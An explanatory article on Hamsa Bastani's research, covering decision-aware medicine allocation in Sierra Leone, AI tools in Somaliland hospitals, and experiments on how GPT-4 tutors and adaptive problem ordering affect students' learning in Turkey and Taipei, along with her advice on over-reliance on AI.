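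### Allocating medicines in Sierra Leone

Every three months, Sierra Leone's government divides a limited supply of essential medicines among more than a thousand health facilities. Some facilities end up with too much while others run out. The government used to allocate the medicines with a spreadsheet that relied mainly on each facility's average use over the previous three months.

A more accurate demand forecast doesn't always lead to a better allocation. Suppose the government has 100 boxes of a medicine for two clinics. The first has 300 boxes and will need 200, while the second has none and will need 100.

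| | Forecast for first clinic | Forecast for second clinic | Total error | Boxes sent to second clinic | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 200 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Forecast B | 120 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 0 |

Forecast A has half the total error of Forecast B, but it leaves the second clinic 40 boxes short while 40 boxes sit in the warehouse. Forecast B is far off about the first clinic, but this does no harm because that clinic needs no delivery under either forecast.

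Decision-aware learning trains the forecasting model to avoid the errors that lead to bad allocations. Chung, Rostami and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Aware Learning for Optimizing Health Supply Chains*, begin with an ordinary forecast. They then calculate how much a small error in each record would affect unmet demand once the government divides the supply, and use this as the record's weight. Finally, they retrain the model to minimize

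the sum over all records of: weight × |forecast demand − actual demand|

In the example, the first clinic's weight would be zero, so training would focus on the second. Earlier methods with the same aim had to solve the allocation problem again at every step of training, and the ones the team tried couldn't handle a dataset this large. The new method solves it once, to set the weights, and works with most standard forecasting models.

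Poor data was the other obstacle. On average, 40% of a facility's records were missing or unreliable, so the team trained a single multitask model on all facilities and products. The model can learn a seasonal pattern from clinics with good records and apply it to those without. But the worst records often come from the poorest areas, where demand may follow a different pattern. The team therefore added a baseline estimate of each facility's needs, using census data, travel times and satellite images that show where people live.

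Before any deployment, Chung and colleagues tested the method on one month of past records for eight medicines. The method left an average of 1.3% of demand unmet, compared with 15% under the government's spreadsheet. They treated recorded demand as true demand, although a clinic that has run out of a medicine can't record the patients it turned away.

#### From five districts to the whole country

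*Improving access to essential medicines via decision-aware machine learning* (Chung, Abdulai and colleagues, 2026) provides the real-world evidence. The government introduced the tool in stages, starting with five of the country's 16 districts, so the researchers could compare districts with and without it. They used synthetic difference-in-differences, which builds a comparison group by weighting the untreated districts so that their past trend matches that of the treated ones. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two groups after the tool arrives. For example, if consumption rose by 25% in the treated districts and 5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 20 percentage points.

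Consumption of the allocated products rose 19% in the treated districts, as estimated by this method. Penn Today's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI* reports a 32% increase for facilities serving poorer and more remote populations.

The method doesn't require the government to choose the pilot districts at random, and it allows for lasting differences between districts. But it can't rule out some other change that reached the pilot districts at the same time as the tool. For instance, if officials had started where supplies were about to improve anyway, the estimate would be too high.

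Consumption is also only a proxy for access to medicine. The dataset released with the paper records how much stock each facility had at the start of a period, how much it received and used, and how much was left. An increase in use probably means that clinics turned fewer patients away. But staff may also prescribe more freely when stock is plentiful, and stock records don't show whether the medicine reached the patients who needed it most or whether they recovered.

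The government later extended the tool to the whole country, and it now helps allocate more than 70 products. The researchers estimate that it covers two million women and children under five, a figure based on the size of the groups the program serves. The 19% estimate comes from the earlier staged rollout. The system costs about $30 a month to run, and the government now owns it.

Officials can override any recommendation, which mattered because some feared being replaced by the tool or blamed for its mistakes. Chung spent weeks training staff in Freetown, the capital, and led the design of a web application that resembled their old spreadsheet.

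Visits to clinics also changed the researchers' assumptions. According to *Behind the Paper*, the team's account of the project, they had wondered whether to favor small rural clinics or keep larger facilities from running out of medicine. They found that small clinics were often unreliable or closed, so patients traveled to larger ones when they urgently needed care. Sending more medicine to the clinic nearest a poor community therefore might not help its residents.

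### Clinical notes in Somaliland

Chung and Bastani studied an AI documentation tool at Somaliland's largest public hospital. The tool made service faster in individual consultations and improved clinical notes. Across the hospital as a whole, however, waiting times didn't fall and the number of patients treated didn't rise.

Speeding up one stage of care generally helps the whole system only if that stage is holding up the rest. Suppose a doctor goes from seeing six patients an hour to seven, but each patient also needs a blood test and the laboratory can do only five an hour. Five patients an hour still finish their visit, and the line at the laboratory grows faster.

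## Experiments with people using AI, and her public advice

The documentation tool in Somaliland took over part of a doctor's work. Bastani has also studied how AI affects people's own skills, beginning with an experiment in which an algorithm gave computer game players a single line of advice.

### One-line tips from an algorithm

Experienced workers often know simple rules that newcomers take a long time to discover. For example, some doctors learn to order lab tests as early as possible because late results hold up everything else. In *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2021), Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri designed an algorithm that finds such rules in records of people's past decisions. They later retitled the paper *Improving Human Sequential Decision-Making with Reinforcement Learning*.

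They tested the algorithm with a game about managing a kitchen. The player assigns tasks to a chef, a sous-chef and a server to get four burgers chopped, cooked and plated. The chef is quick at chopping and cooking but slow at plating, the server is the opposite, and the sous-chef is average at everything. Players have to discover this by trial and error. If the server is free and the only task available is cooking, the player can either have the server cook very slowly or leave the server idle until a burger is ready to plate.

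A tip has the form "in this situation, do that". To find a good one, the algorithm first works out how to play perfectly. It can then calculate Q*, the best total score still possible after a given move in a given situation. Next, it goes through recorded games by people who had no tips and, wherever a candidate tip applies, replaces the player's move with the tip's. It chooses the tip with the highest

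average over recorded games of: the sum over all moments of Q*(situation, move after applying the tip)

If a player's actual move allows a finish in 40 steps at best and the tip's move allows 37, the tip saves three steps. A tip about a move that hardly affects the finish saves almost no steps, however often people get that move wrong. The calculation is approximate because a player who follows the tip will face somewhat different situations later in the game, which the old records don't cover.

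Bastani and her coauthors recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the harder version of the experiment, 1,011 people played two rounds with a full staff and four more after the chef had left. A perfect game without the chef takes 34 steps. For the last four rounds, the researchers randomly gave each player one of three tips or none. One tip came from the algorithm. Another was the tip that earlier players most often picked as the most helpful. The third came from a simpler algorithm that imitates the perfect player's most frequent moves, whether or not they matter much.

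| Source of the tip | Tip | Perfect games in the final round | Average result compared with no tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Server should cook twice | 19% | Better |
| Earlier players | Server should cook once | Under 1% | Better |
| Simple imitation | Sous-chef should plate twice | Under 1% | Worse |
| No tip | None | Under 1% | |

Players with the algorithm's tip averaged 37.1 steps in the final round, significantly fewer than any other group. In their first round without the chef, they already did as well as players without a tip did in their fourth. The tips mattered less in an easier version where the chef stayed. In that version, the algorithm advised that the chef should never plate. Of the players who got this tip, 35% finished with a perfect game, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups.

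Like the Virginia judges, players followed advice selectively. They had just learned never to let the slow server cook, so many ignored the algorithm's tip to have the server cook twice. The share who followed it more than doubled over the four rounds. Still, more people followed the earlier players' tip, which was closer to what they would have done anyway. Players given the algorithm's tip also adopted parts of perfect play that the tip didn't mention, such as having the server chop once.

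A computer can find the exact solution to this small kitchen game, which is rarely possible for a real job. Bastani and colleagues suggest using the best workers' records instead, but they didn't test this. Players also had their tip in every round that counted, so the experiment didn't measure unassisted performance, meaning how well people do a task once they no longer have the AI tool.

### AI tutors in a Turkish high school

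*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), published in PNAS, a leading scientific journal, describes a field experiment in fall 2023 with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. The experiment mainly examined how well students performed without AI help. The 2024 working paper had a blunter title, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

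About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked on practice problems and then took an exam without notes or devices. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted toward students' grades.

The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups, which differed only during the practice period. Since the school places students in ordinary classes at random, this also randomized the students. The researchers left honors classes, which the school fills differently, out of the main analysis. The control group practiced with textbooks and notes. The other two groups also had laptops with a chatbot based on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

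One chatbot, GPT Base, worked much like ChatGPT. Its instructions contained the practice problem and told it to help the student solve it. The other, GPT Tutor, had guardrails, which were instructions to ask what the student had tried, give hints in small steps and never give the full solution. Its instructions also included the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, which teachers at the school had written for each problem.

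In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) that is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. If a student asked for the answer, GPT Base would typically work out the whole solution. GPT Tutor was instructed to start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and to warn students who took the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3.

The table shows average scores as a percentage of full marks. For the two chatbot groups, each figure is the control group's average plus the tool's estimated effect, adjusted for differences such as students' previous grades.

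| Group | Practice, with the tool | Exam, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (1% lower) |

GPT Base users scored 5.4 points lower on the exam than the control group, about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely students' scores are spread). This is a 17% loss, with a margin of error from roughly 3% to 30%. GPT Tutor's estimated effect on the exam is close to zero, but the data are compatible with anything from a 9% loss to a 7% gain. The experiment gives no evidence that GPT Tutor improved learning, although its users did more than twice as well on the practice problems.

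#### Why GPT Base users did worse

The researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, and it was right only 51% of the time. Students might have done badly on the exam because the chatbot taught them wrong methods or because they let it do their practice for them.

To find out which, Bastani and colleagues compared problems on which GPT Base made many errors with problems on which it made few. Its users got lower practice scores on the problems with more errors. But logical errors, by far the most common kind, had no clear effect on scores on the matching exam problems, though they should have lowered them if students had absorbed the faulty reasoning. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as logical errors did, although students at this level should catch arithmetic errors more easily. Both results suggest that students were copying.

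The comparison is inconclusive. By the paper's estimates, about two-thirds of the loss on the exam would remain for problems that GPT Base always got right, but that remainder is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

The chat logs are more direct evidence. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", and in all but a small fraction of conversations, students either asked for the answer or just pasted in the question. GPT Tutor users sent more messages per problem and spent 13% more time with the chatbot. Over the four sessions, they increasingly asked for help with a step or offered their own attempts.

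Students misjudged how much they had learned. GPT Base users didn't think they had learned less or done worse on the exam than they would have without it, and GPT Tutor users thought they had done significantly better. Practice scores were also misleading about the gap between weaker and stronger students, which both tools narrowed during practice but not on the exam.

#### Limits and criticism

The exam came straight after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the loss lasts or grows. Control students had no laptops, so comparisons with them include any effect of having a laptop in class. Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints instead of answers and had the correct solution to work from, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences.

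In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, Dolan (2026) notes that the study covered one subject at one school, when chatbots were still new. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in high school mathematics than GPT-4 did. Students are therefore less likely to learn a wrong method from them, but copying their answers is also a better way to get a high practice score.

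Later evidence from outside Bastani's group suggests the problem isn't confined to one school. FutureEd describes a study of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform that more than four million students use each year. Sina Rismanchian and researchers at McGraw Hill compared students' behavior and performance before and after ChatGPT arrived. FutureEd concludes that many students now finish assignments faster but learn less from them. The study wasn't randomized, so it is harder to rule out the effects of other changes over the same years.

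In the April 2026 blog post *The Wrong Test*, jonjoncardoso (2026) criticizes GPT Tutor because it only avoided harm, and its users did not outperform the group without AI. Bastani's coauthor Alp Sungu addressed the same weakness that month when he told Dolan that the team had "tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". A better tutor might do more, but this experiment can't show that it would.

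Bastani and colleagues posted a revised version on SSRN, a site for working papers, on April 1, 2026. It is longer than the 2024 original, but its abstract gives the same figures of 48%, 127% and 17%.

### Choosing the next problem in Taipei

GPT Tutor helped students only when they asked, and students may be poor judges of when they need help. Bastani discussed this on September 24, 2025, in a talk for the University of Toronto's *SRI Seminar Series*. According to the talk's abstract, she and her colleagues found in chess academies that letting students decide when to request AI help can substantially harm learning by making them less engaged and motivated.

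In March 2026, Chung, Zhang and colleagues, in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, reported on a system that chooses which problem each student should practice next instead of waiting for questions. The team, which included both Bastanis, worked with Taipei's city government to run a five-month Python course in ten high schools, from January to June 2025. All students had the same lectures and the same chatbot, which was instructed to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed order of problems, from easy to hard within each module, or to an order that an algorithm adapted as the student worked.

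Many earlier systems of this kind measure mastery by whether a student's answers are right or wrong. This works badly for programming, because students' code rarely runs correctly on the first try, and a missing bracket counts the same as a complete misunderstanding. The Taipei algorithm uses a language model to estimate how many serious attempts a student needed and whether the student asked the chatbot for explanations or just pressed it for the answer.

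The algorithm describes a student's mastery of a module with three numbers: a starting level, a ceiling and a learning speed. It tracks many possible combinations of these numbers and gives more weight to those that fit what the student has just done. It then simulates sequences of upcoming problems at four levels of difficulty and picks the sequence that should help the student most. It assigns only the first problem in that sequence and plans again once the student has solved it. A student who solved a medium problem after two thoughtful attempts might get a hard one next, while a student who solved it only after repeatedly asking for the answer might get another medium one.

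The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. The researchers excluded students who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, along with some whose program wasn't comparable. Attrition didn't differ significantly between the two groups. On a written exam without devices, students with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The margin of error puts the difference between about 0.02 and 0.28 standard deviations.

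The experiment tested problem order, since both groups used the same chatbot. There was no group without AI, so it can't show whether the chatbot itself helped or hurt. As background, the paper cites a review of 51 studies that found ChatGPT improves learning on average. Springer Nature, the review's publisher, later retracted it over concerns about its reliability, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. The retraction doesn't affect the Taipei result, but it removes one reason to assume the chatbot was helping everyone.

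Beginners' scores rose by 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The Hechinger Report notes that all the students had volunteered. They could earn a certificate for their college applications, so the results might differ in a compulsory class.

Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive order spent longer on them and made more attempts. In a statistical analysis, Chung and colleagues found that this extra engagement could account for nearly all of the gain. They caution that they didn't randomize engagement, so something else may have raised both effort and scores. The adaptive group also got harder problems on average. The team argues that difficulty alone can't explain the gain, but its evidence is a pilot analysis of only 28 students.

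#### Converting the gain into months of schooling

The paper equates the gain with as much as six to nine months of schooling. It uses a World Bank framework in which students in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 standard deviations a year, so a gain of 0.15 is half to three-quarters of a year's progress. The framework's benchmark for a pooled group of countries is lower, at 0.15 to 0.21 a year, which would make the same exam result worth about nine to twelve months.

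Neither benchmark comes from courses like this one. A beginner can go from knowing no Python to writing working programs in one semester, so a standard deviation on a Python exam may represent much less study than one on a test of general skills. In a 2026 interview for the Mack Institute's *Research Spotlight*, Bastani repeated the six-to-nine-month figure but said the conversion was hard to make precisely. She put more emphasis on the gain having required no extra teaching time or work for teachers.

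### Her public advice

Bastani's most frequent warning is about over-reliance. In *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, an undated Knowledge at Wharton interview about the 2024 version of the Turkish study, she worried that people who use AI as a crutch won't build the basic skills they need to use it well later. She advised treating AI as an assistant and checking its work. The Turkish students who copied wrong answers show why checking is difficult. People can't notice a mistake without some of the skill they are handing over to the AI.

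In her September 2025 talk, Bastani reported that training students with "adversarial examples" significantly improved their ability to spot and correct ChatGPT's false statements. The term usually means cases chosen to make a system fail.

She applied the warning to schools in *Back-to-School*, a podcast episode released by August 2025. According to Wharton's summary, she discussed schools that give students AI tools such as Google's Gemini, sometimes without restrictions. She said this can make basic skills harder to build and reduce motivation by taking away the sense of accomplishment. The Turkish experiment supports the point about skills, and the chess study is the closest evidence for the point about motivation. She said schools take the "path of least resistance" and adopt tools without tailored guardrails because they lack money and teacher training. None of her experiments tested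 that explanation.

In the same episode, she warned that AI can reduce contact between students, teachers and parents. In her 2026 interview with the Mack Institute, she said that perhaps half of her students used to come to office hours with questions, but now they ask ChatGPT, and she may not learn what confuses them until the exam, when it is too late to help. She bases this concern on her own experience and that of colleagues. She proposes looking for signs of confusion in students' conversations with AI, as the Taipei algorithm does. Teachers could then see what to go over again, but only if students use a platform that records the conversations, and most students who use ChatGPT on their own don't.

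In medicine, she also advises having people check AI output. Around the launch of the Healthcare Analytics Lab, most likely in late 2023, Penn Today reported that she thought language models were not yet ready for direct use on patients. She suggested having the models draft notes or summaries for a clinician to review and edit. She was still optimistic about the technology, and roughly a year after the launch Penn LDI quoted her as saying that language models had made the potential for improving care grow "enormously".

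Reviewing AI drafts protects patients only if clinicians catch the errors. A doctor who has just examined a patient is much better able to catch them than a student still learning the material. But a busy doctor may skim a fluent draft, and a trainee who has always started from AI drafts may have had less practice deciding what a note should contain.
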